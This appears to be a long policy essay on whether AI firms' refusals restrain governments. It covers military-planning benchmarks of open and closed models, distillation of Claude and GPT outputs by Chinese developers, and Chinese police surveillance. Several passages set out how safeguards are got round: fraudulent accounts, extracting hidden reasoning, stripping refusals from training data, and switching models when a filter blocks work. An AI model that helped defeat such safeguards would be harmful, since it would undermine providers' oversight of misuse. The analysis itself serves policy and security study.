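Khlaaf and colleagues' remedy is less convincing. They want developers to keep personal data out of commercial models' training data, because it can help armies track and target people. But Lavender did not need a commercial model to use personal data. A government that holds its own population's phone records, camera footage and identity files already has better information about them than a chatbot could have picked up from the internet. Removing personal data would do more to protect people from foreign governments that lack those files.

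### Two tests of military planning

General language models matter most for proposing targets and plans, and researchers have directly compared closed and open models on this work. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on mission analysis, the step in which a military staff works out what the problem is before anyone suggests a solution. The staff must identify its tasks, the limits on its actions, its assumptions and the information the commander still needs. Most of the paper's researchers work at Scale AI, which sells military planning software.

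One evaluation used ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, some incomplete or contradictory. Each model wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words, and another AI model graded it against a list of requirements written by experts. In one crisis, the United States is protecting Cuban civilians while preparing plans for regime change that the president has not authorised. A good brief has to point out the tension between the protection mission and those plans, and keep them separate.

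Each requirement is worth 9, 5 or 2 points, and listed mistakes cost 9 or 5. The score is

**Score = (points for requirements met − points for mistakes made) ÷ points available**

Suppose a crisis had only three requirements, worth 9, 5 and 2 points, and one possible mistake that would subtract 9. A brief that met the first two requirements and avoided the mistake would score 14/16, or 0.875. A brief that met all three but made the mistake would score (16 − 9)/16, or 0.44. The difference matters for planning because a staff can fill a gap more easily than it can repair a plan that rests on a false fact.

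A selection of the results:

| Model | Type | Score (95% interval) | Mistakes per brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed | 0.574 (0.504–0.646) | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 0.514 (0.427–0.600) | 4.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 0.505 (0.431–0.579) | 3.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 0.485 (0.411–0.556) | 3.1 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 0.481 (0.414–0.550) | 5.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 0.428 (0.282–0.558) | 4.9 |
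| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open-weight | 0.359 (0.272–0.444) | 4.3 |

The best open model is level with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra within the margin of error. Ten crises are too few to separate models that are close together, so the closed models may still have a modest lead. But the test does separate strong models from weak ones, and the best open model is one of the strong ones. The choice of open model matters a good deal, since DeepSeek, the name that appears most often in the PLA tenders Reuters found, was well behind GLM-5.3.

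The provider's content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's 50 briefs, including all those for one of the crises. Without those nine, the model would have scored 0.510, about the same as GLM-5.3, which completed all of its briefs. A staff that wanted a planning assistant could have avoided the filter by switching to GLM-5.3, with no measurable loss of quality on this test.

The scores call for some caution. GPT-5.6 graded the briefs, although models from two other companies ranked them in nearly the same order, and none favoured its own family by more than 0.03. Four trained military planners agreed only moderately with one another about what counted as a pass, and the AI grader agreed with them to about the same degree. No human staff wrote briefs for comparison, since a planning team would need a week or more for each. The length limit also lowered some models' scores. GPT-6 Astra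 gained 0.078 without it, but the ranking hardly changed.

An earlier test, *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gave nine models 136 situations from real conflicts since 1945, with country and place names removed. Three AI judges scored each answer from 0 to 1 for its choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops. They also checked whether the advice obeyed the laws of war.

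| Group (three models each) | Decision quality in open country or desert | Decision quality in cities | Legal compliance | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0.88–0.94 | 0.71–0.80 | 85–92% | 8–18% |
| Large open-weight | 0.79–0.85 | 0.59–0.64 | 76–82% | 3–5% |
| Small open-weight | 0.33–0.39 | 0.11–0.16 | 31–39% | 1–2% |

The gap between the best closed model and the best large open model was 0.09 in open country and 0.16 in cities. It was also 0.16 where one side outnumbered the other by more than three to one. A government using force against its own population would often face both conditions, so these harder cases may be more relevant.

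The two tests give different results for how far open models trail, and timing is one possible explanation. Li and colleagues ran their tests in January and February 2026, before GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 existed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model included in both tests, beat every open model in the earlier one but scored 0.340 in *MA-Bench*, below GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and two other open models by a fair margin. If the two tests measure the same skill, open models caught up with Gemini 3.1 Pro within months, which is consistent with the general lags described above.

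The historical cases may also have inflated the closed models' scores, because a model that remembered a battle could have had an advantage. Li and colleagues discarded situations that models seemed to remember from their training data, but their more rigorous check needed access to a model's internal calculations, so they could apply it only to open models. The *MA-Bench* crises, by contrast, are new and had never appeared online. Another weakness is that the three judges in *WARBENCH* were also contestants. They came first and second among the closed models and first among the open ones, which could reflect either ability or a bias towards their own answers.

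Other tests provide less evidence about the gap between open and closed models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) ran simulated conflicts with two closed models and Meta's open Llama 3.1, but it measured legal and moral conduct rather than planning skill.

A state without its own frontier developer could now plausibly use GLM-5.3 or its successor to draft plans if a foreign company refuses, provided that officers check the result.

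### Coordinating many machines

A swarm needs software that assigns each drone a task, avoids collisions and adjusts within moments when a drone is lost. Language models are poorly suited to these tasks. One of the requests that Probasco and colleagues found specified deep reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error, usually in simulation. The small agents in the AVIC jamming study learned the same way.

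*WGSR-Bench* (2025) describes a wargame player in which a language model drafts the strategy and fixed rules turn it into moves. The paper concluded that language models were still at an early stage in strategic reasoning. That result is more than a year old, but a better language model in this design would improve the strategy without changing the rules that move the pieces.

Speed is another obstacle. Li and colleagues ran three small language models on a gaming laptop, which they considered a realistic stand-in for equipment at the front. At full precision the models took 27 to 31 seconds to make a decision, against a target of five. Compressing them to save memory made them somewhat faster but considerably worse, with one model's legal compliance falling from 31% to 7.5%. A drone can't wait half a minute for a decision, but a commander planning the next day's flights could wait much longer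 for a large model in a data centre.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Hivemind, made by the American company Shield AI, as a deployed system that can coordinate drone swarms. Their list, which relies on public information from 2019 to 2024, also includes ChatBIT and Scale AI's Defense Llama, two command assistants built on Llama that had reached only the demonstration stage.

China's progress with drone swarms also suggests that leadership in chatbots isn't decisive. *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (Defense News, 2026) reports one Taiwan-based analyst's view that China may have overtaken the United States in AI for drone swarms, although its general models trail. This is one person's opinion about systems that neither government describes in full, but it is plausible because swarms depend heavily on radio links, cheap aircraft and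 practice.

### Replacing the people who supervise

Probasco and colleagues write that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. In an article for Foreign Affairs, summarised in The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, they add that China's leadership distrusts its chain of command and fears being overwhelmed in a fast-moving conflict. Distrust of officers' skill is different from fear that they will refuse orders, but software that replaced their judgement would reduce both problems.

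No model in either planning test comes close to this. The best one in *MA-Bench* got 62% of the items right, and each model's briefs averaged three to five listed mistakes, about two of them critical. These failures would be hard for a lone supervisor to catch, because at least 60% of the missed requirements were left out of the brief entirely, and checking every sentence would not reveal them. Models met 58% of the requirements when a document stated the answer and 33% when they had to infer it.

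The models were weakest when they had to look ahead. They met 72% of the requirements about limits on the operation, which the documents mostly spelled out, but only 31% of those about what the commander would need to know for later decisions. Much of a staff's value lies in raising such questions unprompted. A ruler who replaced his staff with one of these models would probably learn what was already in the reports and miss much of what he needed to ask next.

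Some users don't want legal judgement from a model. In *WARBENCH*, the small models often recommended strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without any sign that they recognised these places as protected. An army that wants to obey the law would have to supervise such a model closely. A ruler planning to shoot at protesters might not care about the legal score, but he would still want the software to distinguish his own police from the crowd.

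Trained refusals are a poor substitute for the human judgement that such a system would remove. The closed models in *WARBENCH* refused situations connected with the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet region, where the violence was comparable. Claude Opus 4.6 refused less often than the other two closed models, and its answers complied with the law more often. A model's refusal rate is therefore a bad measure of how well it would restrain a commander.

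### Which tasks are within reach of open models

| Task | What usually does it | Would a frontier company's refusal matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects on board | A small image model trained for the sensor | Hardly, except for help with training |
| Combining sensor data and intelligence | Matching software, with a language model for text | Little for routine work, perhaps more for conflicting reports |
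| Coordinating many machines | Control software trained in simulation, or fixed rules | Little while the machines are operating |
| Proposing targets and plans | A large general model, with officers checking | Less than it did in early 2026, though evidence on real operations is lacking |
| Replacing supervising staff | People | Possibly a great deal, once any model can do it |

The first three tasks are either within the ability of today's open models or don't need a general model at all. In the past year, open models have probably become capable of planning assistance too, at least for a written brief that officers will check. That judgement relies heavily on ten fictional crises in one American planning tradition, and it doesn't cover choosing targets from live video or revising a plan while the enemy is deceiving the sensors.

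Replacing the supervisors is the task most likely to remain beyond open models, because it needs reliability and foresight that even the best closed models lack. If closed models acquire those skills first, a company's refusal to provide them could delay a ruler who wants to do without officers for at least as long as open models take to catch up. Until then, refusal makes no difference to this task, because no company has a model that can do it. A ruler can already use open models to make do with a smaller staff, but he still needs some officers to find what the models leave out.

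## What distillation copies and what it loses

An open model has the skills its developer gave it. If a government needs a skill that the model lacks, its engineers can try to copy it from a closed model through distillation. The result depends on which of the closed model's answers they collect and how they use them.

### How a student learns from a teacher

The textbook method assumes that the same engineers control both models, as when a company shrinks a large model to fit on a phone. It has four steps:

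1. The engineers choose a set of inputs, such as photographs or questions.
2. The teacher gives a probability to every possible answer to each input.
3. The student does the same, and a formula called the loss measures how far its probabilities are from where they should be.
4. A training program adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats the process many times.

The standard loss adds up two kinds of error:

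**Loss = (1 − α) × E + α × T² × D**

E is the student's error on the true answer, calculated as −ln(s), where s is the probability the student gave to that answer. D is the student's divergence from the teacher, calculated by adding up t × ln(t ÷ s) over every possible answer, where t is the teacher's probability for an answer and s is the student's. D is zero when the two models agree exactly. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts. T is the temperature, explained below.

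Suppose engineers want a small model to label a photograph of a truck. They set α to 0.5 and T to 1 and compare two possible students.

| Model | Truck | Armoured carrier | Bus | E | D | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | | | |
| Student A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Student B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

Both students give "truck" the same probability, so E is the same for both. But Student A also gives "bus" a substantial probability, while Student B, like the teacher, rates "armoured carrier" as more likely than "bus". Student A therefore gets a higher loss and a stronger correction. This correction carries information about which vehicles the teacher treats as similar, which the label "truck" does not contain.

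A strong teacher is often almost certain of its answer, which leaves the student little to learn from the other probabilities. Engineers can flatten the probabilities by dividing both models' raw scores by a temperature, T, before converting them to probabilities. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 become 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14. The factor T² in the training loss keeps the teacher's influence on the student from shrinking as the temperature rises.

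A language model makes the same kind of choice for each token it writes, among tens of thousands of possible tokens or more.

### What outsiders can collect

Customers of a closed model normally see its text but not the probabilities behind it. In the truck example, they see the word "truck" and cannot calculate D. The usual solution is to treat the teacher's text as the true answer and train the student on E alone.

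Asking the same question many times recovers some of what is missing. Out of 100 answers, about 70 would be "truck", 25 "armoured carrier" and 5 "bus", and training on all of them would pull the student towards the teacher's probabilities. This works for a one-word label but would be impractical for a three-page plan, because the teacher would hardly ever write the same plan twice. Outsiders therefore tend to collect one or a few answers to each of a very large number of questions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says that a student's ability depends partly on how many outputs its makers can get and how much computing power they have for training.

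Developers can use the teacher for more than writing answers to imitate. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by a Washington think tank, describes developers using a strong model to invent new exercises, remove errors from training data or grade a student's attempts. Grading can take a student beyond imitation, because the student tries a problem in its own way, the teacher grades the result, and training rewards whatever worked. A strong teacher isn't needed to check a sum, but it is needed for harder grading, such as deciding whether a student has correctly rewritten a large program in another language.

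These indirect uses make it hard to say what counts as a distilled model. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert describes developers who use a GPT model to create data for a small document-reading model, use that model to prepare much more text, and then train a third model on the text. He asks whether the third model is distilled from GPT but doesn't answer the question.

### What hidden reasoning withholds

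Current frontier models usually work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls this text protected reasoning and defines it as the model's internal record for working through a task. A student model that sees only the final plan learns what a good plan looks like, while one that also sees the reasoning can learn how the teacher weighed two routes, noticed a contradiction in the reports and dropped its first idea. Providers therefore commonly hide the reasoning or show only a summary.

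OpenAI tested how much hiding a model's exact reasoning protects against distillation. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes training copies of one student model on a teacher's coding and defensive security work. One copy learned from what an ordinary user sees, which is the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's use of tools. The other learned from the exact reasoning. The copy trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on hacking benchmarks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

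The advantage partly disappeared when both students were trained further with rewards. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the student given the exact reasoning then stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computing tested, and that the other student did better with less. So hiding the reasoning withholds something useful, but a capable developer can make up much of the difference by training. The study covers only hacking and comes from a company with an interest in the result.

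Hiding reasoning also hurts honest users. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) points out that brief summaries make a model's work harder to follow and check. It proposes rewriting the reasoning instead, removing the model's self-talk and reordering its intermediate conclusions, so that people can still read it but student models learn less from it. This matters for automated force because an officer who must approve a proposed target needs to see why the model proposed it.

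### Why refusals need not carry over

Engineers can leave the teacher's refusals out of the training examples. If the teacher refuses 200 of 10,000 questions, they delete those 200 and train on the rest. Often the teacher refuses nothing, because the questions are about ordinary programming or mathematics. The classifiers and account checks that a company runs around its model aren't part of the model's answers, so distillation can't copy them.

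A distilled model can gain skills that its training examples barely cover. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in the company's own research, distilled models gained dangerous biological and hacking skills even when the collected answers contained little about either subject. Anthropic attributes this to general reasoning, which it says improves performance on nearly every task. If that holds for military work, a model distilled from harmless coding answers might also become better at planning raids, though nobody has published a test of this.

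No one has shown how reliably refusals disappear in distillation. In February, Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that distilled models were "unlikely" to keep its safeguards, and by September it was saying flatly that safeguards don't transfer. It published no experiment for either claim. The security company Penligent summarises research in which student models did inherit hidden traits from a teacher model's numbers, code or reasoning, depending heavily on how closely the two models were related. A student might therefore inherit some caution by accident, but this would be little protection against an army, whose engineers could train it out as they would with any open model.

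A distilled student can also acquire restrictions that its teacher never had. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek had used Claude to write harmless substitutes for answers about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to train its own models to steer users away from those subjects. A student trained this way learns its developer's limits on political speech without inheriting Anthropic's limits on force.

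### The allegations against Chinese developers

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting Claude's answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said the accounts had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, violating its terms and its ban on commercial use in China. In September it accused other companies too and reported much larger numbers.

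| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Z.ai, also called Zhipu | None | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
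| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

The September periods differ in length, so the totals don't rank the companies by effort. DeepSeek's two weeks, for example, were busier than Moonshot's average two weeks. Most of the collecting targeted programming, tool use and long autonomous tasks, which are also the skills that command software needs. Anthropic had seen no attempts on its Mythos models, which it doesn't offer to the general public. A company can evidently prevent copying altogether by keeping a model off the market, but the model will then have few customers.

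All the counts come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies, and nobody outside the company has checked them. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of value, since one exchange could be a one-line reply or hours of programming. CNAS cites Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges in the February report contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. CNAS divides that total by three and concludes that each company got far more than the roughly 6.4 billion tokens in the set of worked examples behind DeepSeek's R1 model.

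DeepSeek accounted for under 1% of the exchanges, so the equal split is misleading. If its exchanges were of average length, it collected roughly 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than that one R1 dataset. On the same assumption, MiniMax collected at least 120 billion. The February figures suggest a large effect for MiniMax and a small one for DeepSeek, the company mentioned most in the public debate.

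In February, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs and had got around its access restrictions, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Google reported a single attempt to extract reasoning that used more than 100,000 prompts, but named no company.

The three companies that Anthropic named in February had not answered publicly when TechInformed published its account. China's government has rejected the American accusations as AI "hegemonism" and said that US companies do similar things. The claim about US companies has some truth to it. Lambert recounts that Elon Musk, asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, answered "Partly". Lambert also says that Nvidia's Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open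 models. He considers distillation standard practice and objects to the Chinese developers' false accounts and forced extraction of hidden reasoning, which he wants people to call abuse of access.

### The Kimi K3 dispute

The Trump administration alleged that Moonshot had used distillation to build Kimi K3, the model whose release in July 2026 alarmed Washington. Moonshot denied this, and told Chinese media that the improvements came from changes to the model's architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

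On 30 September OpenAI disclosed an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that the activity began at a low volume on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI attributed a core group of the accounts to people associated with Moonshot, but didn't claim that one actor was behind all the accounts. It didn't publish how many attempts succeeded.

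The collection is unlikely to explain Kimi K3, though Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* suggests that it could. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July, eight days before the peak, and two weeks of low-volume requests can't have contributed much to a model that was nearly finished. The collection would be more useful for a successor.

Anthropic's evidence fits the accusation better. It had counted 3.4 million exchanges by Moonshot in February, and some of the 23 million from May to July may have come before the launch. But Anthropic did not show that any of them were used to train Kimi K3. Both sides could be partly right, since a new architecture can improve the base model while another company's outputs improve the later training. The published weights don't include the training data, so they can't show which side is right.

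### What Chinese military researchers distilled

The documentary evidence of military use is much more modest than the allegations against companies. Reuters' July review, republished in full by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline, was based on more than 60 papers that Sunny Cheung had analysed and about two dozen other cases that Reuters found.

Of the four projects described earlier from that review, the drone's image model and the target recognition at sea come closest to automated force. Reuters names no American teacher for either. Both appear to be standard distillation, in which engineers compress a model they already hold, and an American company's refusal wouldn't prevent that. The other two projects, on military code and social media, used American models, but only for text. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, though the paper that used it came out in 2025. Open models have long surpassed both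 it and Claude 3 Haiku, so losing access to these teachers would hardly slow anyone down today.

Cheung went further, telling Reuters that Chinese military scientists are systematically capturing the reasoning steps of Western models for surveillance, cyber warfare and tactical decisions. He has read far more of the papers than Reuters could describe, and they plausibly intend this. But none of the four cases above shows a tactical system that learned from an American model's reasoning, though published papers may trail secret work by years. Chinese researchers evidently think distillation could hurt them too. In January, the Army Engineering University published a paper on preventing others from copying a model through its public outputs.

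### The November review of industry and universities

In November, Reuters published a second review, covering more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The review, which ran in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that distillation of American models had spread from research into ordinary industry. Its examples are civilian, but they show better than the military papers how little training material a model can need to learn a narrow skill.

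In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for dividing a programming problem among several AI agents, then trained a smaller model to organise such work.

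A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is appealing because a Chinese team has to send a difficult question to the expensive American model only once and can then reuse the answer. A government that wants one skill might need a few thousand good answers, whereas a developer that wants to raise a model's general ability collects millions. Blocking very large distillation campaigns therefore protects a company's general lead better than it protects any single skill.

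Still, a student model usually gains only the skills that its makers target. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the data company Sapien, told Reuters that distilled models remain less capable than their teachers, and that distillation moves selected abilities into a cheaper system without making its owner independent of frontier AI. A planning assistant trained on thousands of model answers may do well on similar problems but badly in a situation those answers didn't cover, and a commander would discover this weakness late.

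The other limit is that the student depends on the teacher. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. When Anthropic released a new Claude model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, for example, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A student can't learn from a teacher before the teacher is available, so distillation can shorten the capability lag but hardly remove it. Kevin Xu, an investor and friend of Lambert's, suggests that this suits the leading American labs, because Chinese companies that depend on copying will not learn how to take the lead, and cutting them off might force them to.

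### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If the American view is right, a company that protected its outputs could delay foreign governments much longer than it does now.

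CNAS, which takes the threat seriously, says nobody can measure the effect of distillation directly. A proper experiment would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. Analysts have neither the model nor the data, and each run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing test scores doesn't help much either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming than on abstract puzzles, but that could be because programming skill is easier to extract or because Chinese companies put their limited computing power into the skills customers pay for.

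The researchers argue indirectly that well-run companies in a highly competitive market wouldn't put so much effort into distillation unless it was worthwhile. This is reasonable, but a cheap shortcut can be worth taking even if it yields only a small part of the progress. They also quote a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai who urged Chinese companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts". The Institute for Progress estimate described earlier would make distillation a very large factor, winning back about half of a 13-month American lead, but there is little evidence for that figure.

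Late 2026 brought something closer to a real test of whether Chinese developers need American outputs, because American companies had tightened their defences. Reuters reported on 26 November that Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), one person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. This is the best evidence so far that a leading Chinese developer needs American outputs to keep its schedule, but it rests on one anonymous account. Any later slowdown will be hard to interpret because new American limits on rented computing power took effect on 19 November.

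On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models about three or four times that size. If independent tests confirm this, it would support the developers' claim that their own engineering matters. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation affect Chinese labs sooner than limits on computing power do, because they hamper the later training behind intermediate releases, while limits on computing power affect the large first stage behind a new flagship.

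Outputs from American models have probably helped Chinese developers a good deal, especially with programming and tool use, but the public record doesn't show that they are the main cause of those developers' progress. If a government wants a substitute, tighter defences against distillation might delay its access to the newest skills by some months, but they wouldn't affect most of what open models can already do.

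### Defences and threatened sanctions

Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning before it responds, blocks requests that its classifiers link to distillation, and can demand proof of identity from suspicious accounts. In the one clear success it reports, Z.ai's staff gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model because the safeguards spoiled the results. They then moved to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, whose protection they judged weaker. When one company defends its models, some of the distillation shifts to other companies' models, so these defences work much better if every leading provider adopts them.

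OpenAI reports that in its own tests, automated attackers trying to recover a model's hidden reasoning from an earlier request had an average success rate of 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. These figures cover only hidden reasoning. Every customer can still see the final answers, and OpenAI's own study found that a student model trained on what users see can do well. OpenAI also says it takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

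The US government has mostly issued warnings. A White House memorandum of April 2026 accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish those responsible. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property. In June, however, Reuters had reported that the administration was holding back a listing of DeepSeek, approved by an interagency committee in 2025, to avoid a quarrel with Beijing (*US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*, The Straits Times, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that by mid-October the administration had listed no Chinese open-model developer over distillation.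 The rule that took effect in November restricts rented computing power.

A contributor to Just Security wants the government to escalate in phases, from the Entity List to restrictions on cloud services and finally to full blocking sanctions. Z.ai's case suggests that the first step alone would achieve little. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping China's military modernise, and Anthropic still counted 3.4 million exchanges from it in the summer of 2026. China could also retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. The legal basis is uncertain too, because distillation itself isn't illegal and it is unclear whether a model's outputs can count as trade secrets.

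None of these measures prevents further copying once a developer has trained a skill into a model and published the weights. Any army can then run that model as a teacher on its own computers, where it has the full probabilities for every token, as in the textbook method, and no provider can see the requests.

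## Open models in state surveillance and policing

To watch a whole population, police need cameras, identity records and a way to analyse what they collect. China had the cameras and records long before chatbots. It launched its national camera network, Skynet, in 2011, and outside estimates of the country's surveillance cameras run to the hundreds of millions. In 2022, police traced people who had joined protests against Covid lockdowns, including some who had covered their faces, and warned them at home. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) argue in *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), that analysing this data and sharing it between departments is at least as hard as gathering it.

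Language and vision models can do part of that work. A language model can judge whether a post is calling for a protest even when it contains no banned words for a keyword filter to find, then summarise a thousand similar posts for an officer. A newer vision model can search recorded video for "a man in a yellow coat handing out leaflets", without the specific face that face recognition needs. The table gives a Chinese example of each kind of work from the ASPI report.

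| Work | What older software does | What a newer model can add | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading messages in bulk | Matches banned words | Judges the meaning of text, images and speech | Baidu's censorship platform screens text, images, audio and video |
| Summarising files | Stores and finds records | Condenses evidence and compares cases | Anhui's case system reportedly cuts prosecutors' review time by 50–70% |
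| Searching video | Matches faces and number plates | Searches by written description | Police in Weiyuan County say their DeepSeek platform analyses suspects' movements and vehicles |
| Ranking people for attention | Scores people on fixed data | Also draws on letters and interview notes | Fujian's prison bureau says it uses DeepSeek to profile prisoners |
| Drafting reports | Fills in templates | Writes a full draft | Shenzhen's courts use a system that drafts judgments for judges to confirm |

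Not all of these systems use open models. If an American company refuses to supply a Chinese police bureau, the bureau can use an open model or buy from a domestic company such as Baidu or iFlyTek. Ryan and colleagues warn that officials and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate, and that some of the claimed abilities may be mostly marketing. The older software was also effective without language models. In 2020, five years before Hangzhou added DeepSeek, a police newspaper reported that the city's system had matched a man on the street to a known fugitive, and that officers had arrested him within 17 minutes.

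### Why errors matter less than in weapons

An army suffers from its own targeting mistakes, because they can kill its soldiers, waste its missiles or leave the enemy unharmed. When surveillance software flags the wrong person, that person suffers most, while the police may lose only a few hours of work.

In Xinjiang, early versions of the software that helped police monitor and arrest Uyghurs wrongly marked some people as high-risk and misidentified others. Police had orders to follow the software without question. Chinese courts seldom correct such mistakes. Prosecutors reported 418 acquittals nationwide in 2024, a conviction rate of 99.7%. Two academics with inside access to a Shanghai case system found that prosecutors told defendants what the system recommended, but did not fully disclose its data, algorithms or accuracy.

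Democracies also place much of the burden on the people they assess. COMPAS, software that several US jurisdictions have used to predict reoffending, showed serious racial disparities. The difference is that American defendants, researchers and journalists could challenge it publicly.

A hypothetical case shows how bad a model can be and still help the police. Suppose they want to find 100 protest organisers among a million social media accounts. Their model flags 80 of the organisers, but also 1% of everyone else:

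- **Organisers flagged:** 80
- **Other people flagged:** 1% × 999,900 = 9,999
- **Share of flagged accounts that belong to organisers:** 80 ÷ 10,079 = 0.8%

More than 99 out of 100 flagged people have not organised anything. An army could not use a targeting system with so many false positives, but the police can use this one to narrow a million accounts to about 10,000. They can then read those accounts more closely, run a second model over them or send officers to ask questions.

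A better model would mainly save labour. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the other accounts, the list would shrink to about 1,080. An officer checking five people a day would need 216 working days to get through it, instead of about 2,016. A state with many officers can therefore make up for a weaker model by using more of them, which an army usually can't do when a missile is in the air.

Some errors do harm the state. The 20 organisers the model missed might bring out a crowd, and harassing thousands of uninvolved people may create new opponents. In a fast-moving crisis, the police may not have 2,000 working days to spare. A fallback model is therefore most clearly adequate for routine monitoring, where the police have time to check its results and nobody punishes them for being wrong.

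### DeepSeek in Chinese policing

*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, an October 2025 Jamestown Foundation study by Cheung and Lau, mainly covers the army but briefly describes police use. It reports that Chinese police are adding DeepSeek to video surveillance to analyse faces, vehicles and crowd behaviour in real time and to predict trouble. They are also testing it for combining case data, writing incident reports and advising officers on the spot. Most of these uses are pilots, and local police bureaus still rely heavily on manpower.

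The evidence on police use comes mainly from 2025 articles in Chinese policing journals and a security-industry magazine. It is weaker than the evidence on military use, which draws on procurement notices. One article, from a police college in Guangzhou, is a theoretical argument that DeepSeek will strengthen the police. Such articles are good evidence of what police academics recommend, but not of what an ordinary police station uses.

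Cheung and Lau write that the police mostly use DeepSeek for drafting documents and other basic tasks, and cite Minxin Pei's book *The Sentinel State*. The book came out in 2024, before the wave of police announcements about DeepSeek in 2025, so it isn't evidence of how the police used the model that year. The claim is still plausible, since drafting is an easy place to start. The video analysis probably depends on separate vision software, because DeepSeek's best-known models of 2025, R1 and V3, work with text.

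The ASPI report cites more direct evidence, including announcements by the authorities themselves. Besides Hangzhou and Weiyuan, many local police bureaus said in 2025 that they had adopted DeepSeek, often for assessing risks, dispatching officers or analysing data. These announcements are fairly strong evidence that adoption is widespread, but they don't show how often officers use the model or how often it is wrong.

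Chinese police also had their own reasons to avoid American models. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* describes a 2024 article by researchers at the People's Public Security University of China, who warned that careless use of ChatGPT could undermine the Communist Party's ideological leadership of intelligence work. They worried that a model trained largely on English text would spread "Western capitalist values". Where police leaders share this view, an American company's ban has little effect because they had already decided not to use its models.

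### Censorship and the classifier trained with Claude

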